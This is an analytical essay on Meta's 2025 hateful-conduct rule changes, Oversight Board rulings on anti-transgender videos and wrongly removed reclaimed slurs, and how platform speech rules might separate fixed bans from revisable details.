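Zuckerberg said the changes were about "restoring free expression", as PinkNews' *Anti-trans posts can stay, Meta board rules* (2025) reports. In the video announcing them, he said the old restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender were "out of touch with mainstream discourse" and called the recent elections a cultural tipping point. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global policy, argued that people should be able to say on its platforms what they can say on television or in Congress. Both men openly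 appealed to prevailing standards, as the appeals judges did in the *ONE* case, but Meta used current opinion to permit more speech.

GLAAD objects that the wording of the new rules is itself demeaning. In GLAAD's *META OVERSIGHT BOARD ALLOWS ANTI-TRANS HATE FROM OTHERS* (2025), its president, Sarah Kate Ellis, says that the humanity of gay and transgender people "is not a matter of 'public debate'". The group also objects to Meta's stated plan to rely mainly on users' reports to find less severe violations, because this leaves more of the work to the people under attack. The Advocate gives "There's no such thing as trans children" as an example of a post the new rules allow. According to PinkNews, some Meta employees took time off in protest, reportedly calling themselves mentally ill.

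The critics' best point is that open debate, which Meta gives as the reason for the exception, does not require it. Users can argue about religious teaching on homosexuality, or about who should use which toilet, without calling anybody insane. If debate did require that insult, it would be hard to explain why Meta forbids it in debates about immigration or religion. Meta's best reply is that some people sincerely believe that being gay or transgender is a disorder, as psychiatrists officially classified homosexuality until 1973, and that a ban on the insult would also prohibit that opinion. But the exception also allows the bare insult, so it is wider than this reply can justify.

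Meta's reasons for changing its rules in January 2025 are partly on the record. Public opinion had moved in the direction Zuckerberg described, but not far enough to explain all of the new wording. Most Americans still accepted gay relationships, so calling gay people mentally ill was hardly a mainstream view. No American law required the change. Meta deleted the claim about offline violence without publishing any evidence against it, and research on Germany and the United States mostly supported the claim.

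A political motive fits the timing better. Meta announced the revision thirteen days before the inauguration of Donald Trump, who had threatened Zuckerberg with prison. On the day of the announcement, a reporter asked Trump whether Meta was responding to his threats, and he answered "probably". Zuckerberg said Meta would work with Trump against foreign governments that pushed American companies to censor more. Zuckerberg may also have believed in the change, since in 2018 he had defended giving users wide freedom to post. Meta has released no internal documents that would show how much each motive mattered.

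### Two videos about transgender people

Three months later the Oversight Board ruled on two videos from 2024 that Meta had left up. In one, a woman films herself confronting a transgender woman in a university toilet. The caption calls the student a "male student who thinks he's a girl" and asks why "this" is tolerated. The other shows a transgender girl winning a state-level track race. The caption names her, although she was under 18, and calls her a "boy who thinks he's a girl". The first had about 43,000 views and the second about 140,000.

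The Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (April 23, 2025) upheld Meta's decision in both cases. All the members agreed that neither post broke the new Hateful Conduct rules, but they disagreed about the old rules and about human rights law, which the Board applies to Meta because Meta has committed to UN principles on business and human rights.

The majority thought the posts would have been allowed even before January. In its view, denying the existence of transgender people would take a more sweeping statement, such as that nobody is transgender. It also found no call for exclusion, since neither post asked anyone to remove the student or disqualify the runner. The minority read the phrase "thinks he's a girl" as treating every transgender identity as a delusion, and considered the posts an attack on transgender people's place in society.

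Both groups then applied the six-part Rabat test for incitement and reached opposite results.

| Question | Majority | Minority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context | Transgender people face violence, but policy debate does not by itself incite it | Violence and discrimination are getting worse, so Meta must take more care |
| Speaker | Influential, but with no formal authority over others | Influential, with a large following and links to past harassment and threats |
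| Content and intent | No call for violence or discrimination | Deliberate attacks on two identifiable people and on a whole group |
| Likelihood of harm | Neither likely nor imminent | The posts add to a climate that makes violence more likely |

Most of the disagreement is about the last row. The majority asked whether these two posts would probably lead to an attack, while the minority asked whether posts of this kind make attacks more common, and argued that if Meta waited for an imminent attack it would act too late. That worry is sensible, but the minority's reasoning gives up most of what the Rabat test requires and would also count a great deal of harsh political speech as incitement. The majority also argued that removing such posts drives prejudiced people to other platforms, where they meet mostly people who agree with them. This may be true, but the decision offered no evidence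 for it.

The minority is more persuasive about the runner. Meta's separate bullying rule protects minors from claims about their gender identity unless they are public figures who have engaged with their fame. Meta treated the girl as such a public figure partly because she had spoken to her school newspaper the year before. The whole Board thought that reason inadequate, but the majority counted her choice to enter a state championship that would draw attention toward that status. The minority called this "circular cruelty" because it leaves a transgender child to choose between giving up her sport and accepting the abuse.

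The majority relied heavily on the fact that toilets and sports are subjects of "ongoing public debates". Saskatchewan's appeal court had treated Hugh Owens's advertisement similarly. Several members of the majority added that Meta could forbid misgendering, provided the rule was clear and the company applied it consistently, but they thought human rights law did not require it to. On their view, two platforms could have opposite rules on misgendering without either violating anyone's rights.

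The decision also shows that some of the exceptions existed before the January revision. Meta's unpublished guidance already let users call for excluding transgender athletes from sports, and its internal teams could allow similar calls about toilets. In the revision, Meta published both exceptions and told ordinary moderators to apply the second. The Board welcomed the openness, but said Meta had announced the wider changes hastily and had not shown publicly what it had done to assess their effects. The 658 public comments the Board received on the two videos all predated the revision, so none discussed it.

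Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of Meta's Oversight Board, defended its approach in the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address 'human rights impact'*. He said free speech has "got to cut both ways", protecting conservative and progressive views alike, and that the Board would draw the line at speech likely to cause real physical harm. He cited its ruling against posts that supported anti-Muslim and anti-migrant riots in Britain, which was part of the same batch of decisions.

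In *Meta’s Oversight Board Gives Hate a Pass*, Kayyali (2025), a former officer of the Board, reads the outcome as surrender. Kayyali identifies the account as Libs of TikTok, lists threats against hospitals and schools that followed its posts, and faults the majority for ignoring this history. Kayyali also relays a *Washington Post* report that Kaplan and another senior Meta executive told the Board the cases were especially sensitive, though they did not tell it how to rule. The criticism of the majority is fair, since the account's record bears directly on the likelihood of harm. The report about the executives is suggestive but proves little, since the Board was openly divided and used the same decision to criticise Meta's rewrite of its rules.

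### The word "transgenderism"

Besides ruling on the videos, the Board asked Meta to stop using the word "transgenderism" in its policy. The word suggests that being transgender is an ideology rather than an identity, and the Board thought rules need neutral language to be legitimate. It proposed "discourse about gender identity and sexual orientation" instead. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on particular posts but may decline its policy recommendations.

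Meta has neither accepted nor refused the Oversight Board's recommendation to remove the word. In June 2025, Meta said on its page *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024) that it was "assessing feasibility" and that clear rules may sometimes need words that offend some people. It also said it had assessed the risks of the January changes beforehand, but gave no details. In March 2026, Meta was still assessing the recommendation, according to a status report that Turner (2026) introduced for the company in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. Meta pointed out there that its policy covers attacks on people rather than concepts, but this does not answer the Board's complaint that the word turns a group of people into a concept. The policy still contained the word in late November 2026, nineteen months after the recommendation.

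Changing three or four words would take Meta almost no effort and would not alter what anyone may post, so feasibility is an odd reason for the delay. Meta may prefer the word, or it may not want to be seen giving way to either side, but it has not said whether either is true.

### Slurs that their targets have reclaimed

While Meta was loosening its rules on insults, its moderators kept removing posts in which gay people used old insults about themselves. In September 2025 an Instagram user in Brazil posted nine images honouring older lesbian couples, whom she called "grandmothers". She wrote that families had described such women as spinsters or very close friends even when they had lived together for decades, and that many had hidden their relationships for fear of stigma or being forced into institutions. Meta removed one of the images as hateful conduct.

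Two of the other images contained *sapatão*, a Portuguese slur for lesbians. The Advocate's *Meta mishandled lesbian content on Instagram* roughly translates the slogan on one of them as "Every lesbian is powerful". The user explained in her appeal that lesbians like her use the word to strip it of its negative meaning. Meta's policy allows this kind of reclamation, in which members of a group take up an insult as a term of pride or friendship.

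The image that Meta deleted did not contain the slur. The Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* reports that Meta admitted the error and restored the image after the Board raised the case. The Board announced this outcome on April 28, 2026, about seven months after the user posted the tribute to women whom others had kept hidden. In an earlier case about a post with several images, the Board had found that the review system did not show moderators all of them.

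The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (June 2026) covers five more cases in which Meta removed a post over a slur and restored it only after the Board selected the case.

| Country | What the user posted |
| --- | --- |
| Greece | A podcast clip in which a drag queen describes herself with a Greek slur for gay men |
| Germany | A video by a Turkish speaker in Berlin who applies a Turkish slur for gay men to himself |
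| Ecuador | A comment calling a friend "my cholo", a word once used to demean Indigenous and mixed-race people |
| United States | A rap battle in which a white rapper answers a Black rapper's use of a racial slur with a slur for white people |
| India | A tribute to Udaiya Chamar, who fought British rule in the nineteenth century |

In the Indian case, the supposed slur was part of the man's name. People have used "Chamar" as a caste insult, but many Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste order, now use it with pride. Anyone who told his story using his name risked having the post removed.

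Meta's exceptions covered all of these cases, so the errors came from how moderators applied the rule. A moderator or a program can recognise a listed word in a second, but the exception depends on who is speaking, to whom and in what tone. With many posts to review, they enforce the ban on the word and miss the exception. The people a slur targets are the most likely to use it about themselves, so these errors fall on the people the rule is meant to protect. In 2025 Meta's rules let users call a gay man mentally ill, while Meta removed the Greek drag queen's podcast clip.

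In 2020, Meta defined slurs as words "commonly used as insulting labels", a definition based on usage, which can change. It later changed the definition to words that are "inherently offensive", and now to words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation". If the harm lies in the word itself, nobody could reclaim it, yet the same policy makes an exception for people who do. The older definition fits the evidence better, because friends can use "cholo" as a greeting even though it can be an insult from a stranger.

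The Board picked all six errors because Meta had conceded them, so they cannot show how often this happens. Measuring the rate would require knowing what share of slur removals are mistaken in each language. The Board asked Meta in 2024 to publish its internal accuracy checks in a form that allows such comparisons, but Meta had still not shared the data when the June cases appeared. Only one of the five posts was in English, which fits the Board's suspicion that moderation is worse in other languages but does not prove it.

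A rule against slurs also has to catch people who use them to express hatred. On December 2, 2026, the Oversight Board announced a review of Meta's decision to disable an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name (*Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*, 2026). The profile picture showed Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders of the twentieth century. A list of forbidden words would flag both this account and the Greek drag queen, so a moderator would have to look at the picture to tell them apart.

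## Which parts of a content rule should be fixed and which open to revision

Meta has banned slurs throughout this decade, but it has defined the word "slur" in at least three ways. Most content rules can be divided in a similar way, into a lasting ban and changeable details. Besides the wrong it forbids, a rule usually has a list of protected groups, exemptions, examples for moderators and a way to appeal, and a company can make some of these parts harder to change than others. A platform's owners can always rewrite a rule, so "fixed" here means hard to change, for instance because the company has promised to give long notice and consult an outside body first.

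### Three rules in 1958, 1996 and 2026

Suppose an American company has run a public message board since the 1950s and could have adopted any of three rules:

- the accepted-morals rule: "no content contrary to accepted morals"
- the attacks rule: "no attacks on people for a protected characteristic"
- the incitement rule: "no incitement likely to cause violence"

In this example, moderators review the same four posts in 1958, 1996 and 2026, and they take "accepted morals" to mean whatever most Americans believe at the time. One user argues for interracial marriage and another for same-sex marriage. A priest argues against same-sex marriage on religious grounds. The fourth user, who has many followers, calls on them to attack gay couples. The company's protected characteristics are race and religion in 1958, and they include sexual orientation by 2026. In 1996, companies differ on whether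 to include it.

| Rule | Year | Plea for interracial marriage | Plea for same-sex marriage | Religious argument against same-sex marriage | Call to attack gay couples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted morals | 1958 | Removed | Removed | Allowed | Uncertain |
| Accepted morals | 1996 | Probably allowed | Removed | Allowed | Removed |
| Accepted morals | 2026 | Allowed | Allowed | Probably removed | Removed |
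| Attacks | 1958 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Attacks | 1996 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on the list |
| Attacks | 2026 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Removed |
| Incitement | 1958 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Removed |
| Incitement | 1996 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Removed |
| Incitement | 2026 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Removed |

Only the accepted-morals rule would have silenced reformers. In 1958, when 4% of Americans approved of interracial marriage, it would have removed both pleas. In 1996 it would have removed the plea for same-sex marriage, which 27% supported. By 2026 it might remove the priest's statement instead, although about a third of Americans still agree with him. The rule might not even have protected gay couples from violence in 1958, when the police were raiding gay bars and a moderator could have guessed that many people approved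 of treating gay people roughly.

The attacks rule leaves all three arguments up in every year, but only if moderators read "attack" narrowly. A segregationist in 1958 could have called the plea for interracial marriage an attack on the white race, and a moderator today could call the priest's argument an attack on gay people. The rule's other weakness is that it protects only the groups on its list. In 1958 the company would have left up a call to beat gay couples because nobody had thought to list them.

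The incitement rule leads to the same decisions in all three years, but a small change in wording would spoil it. When E. R. Franklin handed out *The Crisis* in Mississippi, a mob beat him. A ban on "content likely to cause violence" would have removed his magazine. The rule therefore has to cover only violence that the speaker urges. American lawyers call the broader ban a heckler's veto, because it lets a hostile crowd decide who may speak.

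These results favour keeping the ban on urging violence and the protection for argument fixed, and leaving the list of groups and the examples of insults open to revision. People who disagree about moral truth can agree to this. Mill's followers want argument protected because any opinion may turn out to be right, and Mill would have punished a speaker who inflamed a mob. A realist who accepts Huemer's account needs reformers to be heard. Waldron's proposal restricts only the most abusive forms of speech, and an expressivist can commit to both principles. They disagree about abuse that doesn't call for any action, such as a poster depicting Black people as apes, which Waldron would ban permanently and Rauch would leave up and answer.

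### What easy revision costs

If rules are easy to revise, mistaken ones tend to be dropped sooner, but sound ones are also more likely to be dropped. Suppose a company reviews its rules at the end of every year. Under a slow procedure, it has a 5% chance each year of dropping a mistaken rule and a 1% chance of dropping a sound one. A quicker procedure, with less discussion before each change, raises these chances to 25% and 5%. A rule with a yearly chance *p* of being dropped stays in force for an average of (1 − (1 − *p*)^10) / *p* of the next ten years.

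| Over ten years, on average | Slow procedure | Quick procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years a mistaken rule stays in force | 8.0 | 3.8 |
| Years without a sound rule | 0.4 | 2.0 |

If a company has twenty rules and two are mistaken, the quick procedure would avoid 8.5 years of bad rules but lose 27.7 years of good ones. If a year under a bad rule does as much harm as a year without a good one, the quick procedure is better only when more than about 27% of the rules are mistaken.

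These numbers are only illustrative, and the model leaves out a good deal. For example, companies can bring back a rule they have dropped, and they may lack rules they ought to have, as the message board did in 1958. But the calculation suggests using different procedures for different parts of a rule. A company can be nearly certain that it should forbid calls for murder, so it should make that ban very hard to repeal. It should be much less certain about its list of insulting phrases, perhaps a third of which are out of date or catch harmless uses, and it can revise that list quickly.

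Bans on argument are an exception, because they silence the people who would point out the mistake. Not banning arguments in the first place helps more than reviewing the bans often.

A procedure that dropped mistaken rules 25% of the time and sound ones 1% of the time would be better than either of these. To get closer to it, a company needs information that helps it tell mistaken rules from sound ones.

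### Tests from human rights law

Human rights lawyers judge restrictions on speech by a three-part test of legality, legitimate aim and necessity, which the UN Human Rights Committee explained in a 2011 commentary on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A restriction must be set out in a public law that is precise enough for people to know how to behave and does not give officials unlimited discretion. It must serve one of the aims that the Covenant names. It must also be necessary, so a government has to choose the least intrusive measure that would work and show "a direct and immediate connection" between the speech and the threat.

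The accepted-morals rule fails the legality test because users cannot know in advance what moderators will think the public accepts. Its aim is also doubtful. The Covenant lists public morals as a permitted aim, but the Committee requires states to rely on principles that do not come from a single tradition. It also says that no state may use the permitted aims to silence people who advocate human rights. The Committee would have rejected Mississippi's 1920 act on that ground alone, even though a printer could easily tell what the act forbade.

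The test was written for states, but a company can apply it to itself by publishing its rules, stating the harm each one prevents, and checking whether a milder measure than deletion would be enough. Unpublished exceptions, such as those Meta kept for speech about toilets and sports before 2025, fail the test's legality requirement even when they favour speakers.

The Rabat Plan's six factors help with the harder question of when speech amounts to incitement. Suppose that someone posts a gay couple's address and writes, "Burn them out tonight." According to OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013), which contains the plan, a court would consider:

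- Context: a mob attacked a gay bar in the same town yesterday.
- Speaker: the author is a popular preacher whom his followers trust.
- Intent: he means to stir up hatred.
- Content and form: the words are direct and contain no argument.
- Extent: 200,000 people saw the post, and some of them live near enough to act on it.
- Likelihood: there is a reasonable probability of an attack that same night.

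If the author is instead a teenager with twelve followers, joking about a couple in a television drama, most of the answers change. Faith4Rights' *Threshold test* (2022), a one-page summary of the plan, says that a statement must meet all six parts to be a crime. A company does not need to require all six before removing a post, because it cannot send anyone to prison and can restore a post it removed by mistake.

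A moderator in 1958 could have asked these questions about the preacher and reached the same answers as a moderator today. The only exception is incitement to discrimination or hostility, which the plan also covers, because judging it would still require a moral view.

### Protected groups and protected arguments

Closed lists of protected groups go out of date. The Covenant's article on incitement leaves out sexual orientation, though OHCHR notes that some countries have added grounds. The Covenant's general ban on discrimination is more flexible, because its list ends with "other status". In 1994, 28 years after the UN adopted the Covenant, the Human Rights Committee read "sex" in that list to include sexual orientation.

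Even a list that names the right traits can produce odd results. In 2017 reporters found that Facebook's rules protected white men from hate speech but not Black children, as Douek (2021) recounts in *Governing Online Speech*. The moderators were following the list exactly, because race and sex were protected characteristics but age was not, and adding "children" to "Black" cancelled the protection.

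A platform could end its list of protected traits with "or a comparable trait" and explain what makes a trait comparable, perhaps that people cannot easily give it up and that others have used it to deny them equal treatment. This would exclude landlords and football fans, although people would still argue about cases such as political beliefs. The company should announce each addition before enforcing it. Removing a group should take longer than adding one, because a mistaken removal exposes the group's members to abuse, while a mistaken addition takes away only users' freedom to abuse them, as long as arguments stay protected.

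The protection for arguments should apply to every subject. A rule might let users argue for or against any law, institution, doctrine or custom, whichever group it affects, as long as they do not degrade people or urge others to harm them. The priest could say that same-sex marriage is a sin, and his critics could say that his church is cruel, but neither could call the other vermin. This rule would not allow insults on any subject, whereas Meta's 2025 policy made an exception for insults about mental illness.

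Uncomfortably, the general rule would also protect a polite plea to bring back segregation. A company that wants to remove that plea has to treat racial equality as a settled question, as Waldron does, and say so in the rule. If it stretched the word "attack" to cover the plea, moderators could stretch it to cover the priest as well. Alternatively, the company could leave the plea up but not recommend it to anyone, which fits Howard's view that amplifying wrongful speech is worse than hosting it. This is probably the better choice while such pleas persuade few people, since it avoids banning argument. The choice would be much harder if the plea began to attract a large following.

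### Categories and balancing

Evelyn Douek writes that content moderation has "no end-state" with stable rules. American platforms began with categorical rules, under which a moderator decides what kind of post something is and the penalty follows automatically. Douek prefers proportionality, the method that most constitutional courts outside the United States use. Under this method, the decision-maker weighs the speaker's interest against the interests of others and chooses the mildest measure that works, such as adding a label, showing the post to fewer people or blocking it in one country.

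Douek also argues that at this scale a company has to choose which mistakes it would rather make. In March 2020 Facebook banned advertisements for medical masks to stop people profiting from the pandemic. Its software then obstructed volunteers who were sewing masks for hospitals, while some scam advertisements stayed up. Stricter enforcement would have stopped more scams but also obstructed more volunteers.

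Even when nobody disputes the moral judgment behind a ban, a company may still have to decide how to enforce it. Cloudflare, an internet services company, offers its customers a tool that compares uploads with known images of child sexual abuse, and it had to decide how close a match should be before the tool flagged an image. If the setting is too strict, the tool misses abuse, and if it is too loose, false alarms waste investigators' time. Cloudflare let each customer choose the setting. A company can therefore keep a ban permanently and still adjust its enforcement.

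Balancing can fail unpopular minorities. In 1957, a judge who weighed most Americans' disgust against the interests of *ONE*'s few readers would have ruled against the magazine. Douek concedes that balancing does not fully constrain the people who do it, and that companies have no particular skill at it. She describes a platform weighing rights as having only "a hammer while wearing a blindfold". One remedy is a fixed rule about what counts against a post. Danger, threats and exclusion from the conversation would count, but the majority's disapproval would not.

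Platforms can then use categorical rules for clear cases and balancing for the rest. They should remove a call to murder regardless of its author's interest in posting it, and leave up an argument for equal rights no matter how many people it offends. Insults, stereotypes and ambiguous jokes fall between these cases, and moderators need room for judgment there because context matters. Douek's later work on moderation as a system has critics, and the title of one reply, *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, suggests that she misrepresents other scholars.

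Her practical proposals are less controversial and would give a company much of the information it needs to find its mistakes. The company should publish its error rates and its reasons for each rule, including the interests it weighed, and give users a reliable way to appeal. Testing a rule before adopting it also helps. Facebook took nearly a year to write its ban on white nationalism, largely because it was working out what other speech the ban might catch by accident.

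Scheduled reviews are better than appeals at finding mistaken rules. After Meta's 2025 revision, the Oversight Board asked the company to report publicly every six months on how the changes affected gay and transgender users. Evan Williams's sunset clauses go further by ending a rule unless someone renews it. They suit a restriction the company is unsure about, but not a ban on calls for violence, because the ban would end if a deadlocked committee failed to renew it.

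### Different moralities at the same time

The table's comparison across years could also be made across countries. If a company applied the accepted-morals rule worldwide today, the rule would treat a plea for same-sex marriage in Uganda much as it would have treated one in America in 1958.

Moderators still need to know local morals, because these affect what causes harm. A company can treat local opinion as evidence of danger without using it as the standard for judging posts. Douek cites a woman in India who reported a photograph of herself in a swimming pool with a man, both fully clothed. Facebook learned that her family and culture would not accept such behaviour and that someone had posted the picture to harass her. The company could remove the picture without agreeing that she had done anything wrong. A post that names a man as gay may be harmless in Amsterdam but put him in serious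 danger in Kampala.

Local law is a separate constraint, since a government may fine a company or arrest its staff. Blocking a post only in the country concerned, and telling users that the law required it, does less damage than adding that law to the worldwide rules. Companies also misread foreign laws. The Washington Examiner opinion article *In search of principles to govern free speech, hate speech* describes how Google withdrew a betting firm's content over New Zealand's gambling laws, apparently because Google interpreted them differently from the agency that enforces them.

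### Old labels and new words

Platforms do much of their enforcement with software trained on posts that people labelled in the past. If a company changes its definition of a slur but keeps the old training data, the software may keep applying the old definition.

In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested twenty language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Most were worse at spotting hateful posts from later years. GPT-4o, the best of them, scored 0.76 on hateful posts from 2017 and 0.60 on those from 2022, where 1 is perfect. The researchers suggest that the models rely too much on older meanings of words. For example, "gammon" meant ham before it became a British political insult.

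Changing language is probably only part of the reason. Judging by the scores of a model that labelled every post harmless, harmless posts rose from about half of the sample in 2017 to about 70% in 2022. A classifier that makes errors at a constant rate will score worse on hateful posts as they become rarer, so the changing mix could account for most of GPT-4o's decline.

A second experiment avoids the problem. The researchers replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a newly coined word or a new usage that left the meaning unchanged. Six of the twenty models changed their verdict on more than a tenth of the sentences. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

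Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, report that language models tend to treat a word that is offensive today as if it had always been offensive, so they hid each word from the model and showed it only the dictionary definitions. Software with this bias might delete a quotation from a 1920 magazine that used words considered polite at the time.

*Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) describes research on Italian posts about immigrants in which detection software improved greatly when its training data came from close to the time of the test posts, but not when it was simply given more data. A company that revises a rule therefore also has to relabel recent posts and retrain its software.

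### Vagueness, capture and delay

Words like "attack", "degrade" and "comparable trait" are vague, and vague rules are easy to abuse. The Washington Examiner article reports that universities have dismissed professors for quoting other people's offensive words in class. Nadine Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that language is too imprecise to specify hateful speech in advance. She favours an emergency test, under which a government may punish speech only if it directly and imminently causes specific, serious harm that nothing short of censorship can prevent. Of the message board's three rules, only the incitement rule would pass this test.

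Strossen's test is simpler than the proposals above and harder for officials to misuse. But a platform that adopted it would leave the ape posters up and ignore harm that builds up slowly. Research on Germany's law against illegal posts suggests that removing abuse may prevent some attacks that would not have counted as imminent. Greater precision is not enough either, since Facebook's rule on white men and Black children was very precise. Publishing past decisions with reasons would help more than longer definitions, because users could compare their posts with real cases.

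People in power can also turn a rule to their own purposes. OHCHR found that many countries fail to prosecute real incitement while using vague incitement laws to persecute minorities, a pattern it called "pervasive". When diplomats were drafting the UN's human rights texts, Eleanor Roosevelt warned that a ban on hate speech would encourage governments "to punish all criticisms". The Danish lawyer Jacob Mchangama points out that the Nazis, once in government, used against their opponents the same laws that the Weimar Republic had used against Nazi propaganda. This example is weaker evidence than OHCHR's finding, because the Nazis suspended free expression by decree within weeks of taking office and hardly needed the older laws.

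Fixing a clause gives limited protection against capture. Elon Musk's company deleted its rule on misgendering without a public explanation, and no clause in the rule could have stopped it. A promise to give notice and publish reasons at least makes such a change visible and embarrassing. Fixing the wrong clause would be worse than fixing none, because it could make a bad rule permanent, as Mississippi's legislators would gladly have done with their ban. The two clauses proposed here are safer than most, since a rule that protects argument is hard to use to close a debate. The ban on incitement carries more risk, because a hostile government can describe a peaceful protest as a call for violence.

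Revising a rule takes time, and the delay mostly harms the targets of abuse, who lose protection if a company suspends the rule during the debate. Keeping the rule in force during a review avoids this but also prolongs any mistake in it, so this approach makes most sense for rules that prohibit abuse without restricting arguments.

Procedures can also cause harm. Nine users reported the video of a transgender woman in a university toilet, but Meta's bullying rule required her to report it herself before the company would treat the remarks about her gender as a violation. The Oversight Board recommended letting users choose trusted accounts to report such posts for them. According to OHCHR, victims of incitement also seldom go to court, partly because many do not know their rights or do not trust the judges. A company that judged its rules mainly by the appeals it received would hear far more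 from people whose posts it had deleted than from the people those posts attacked.
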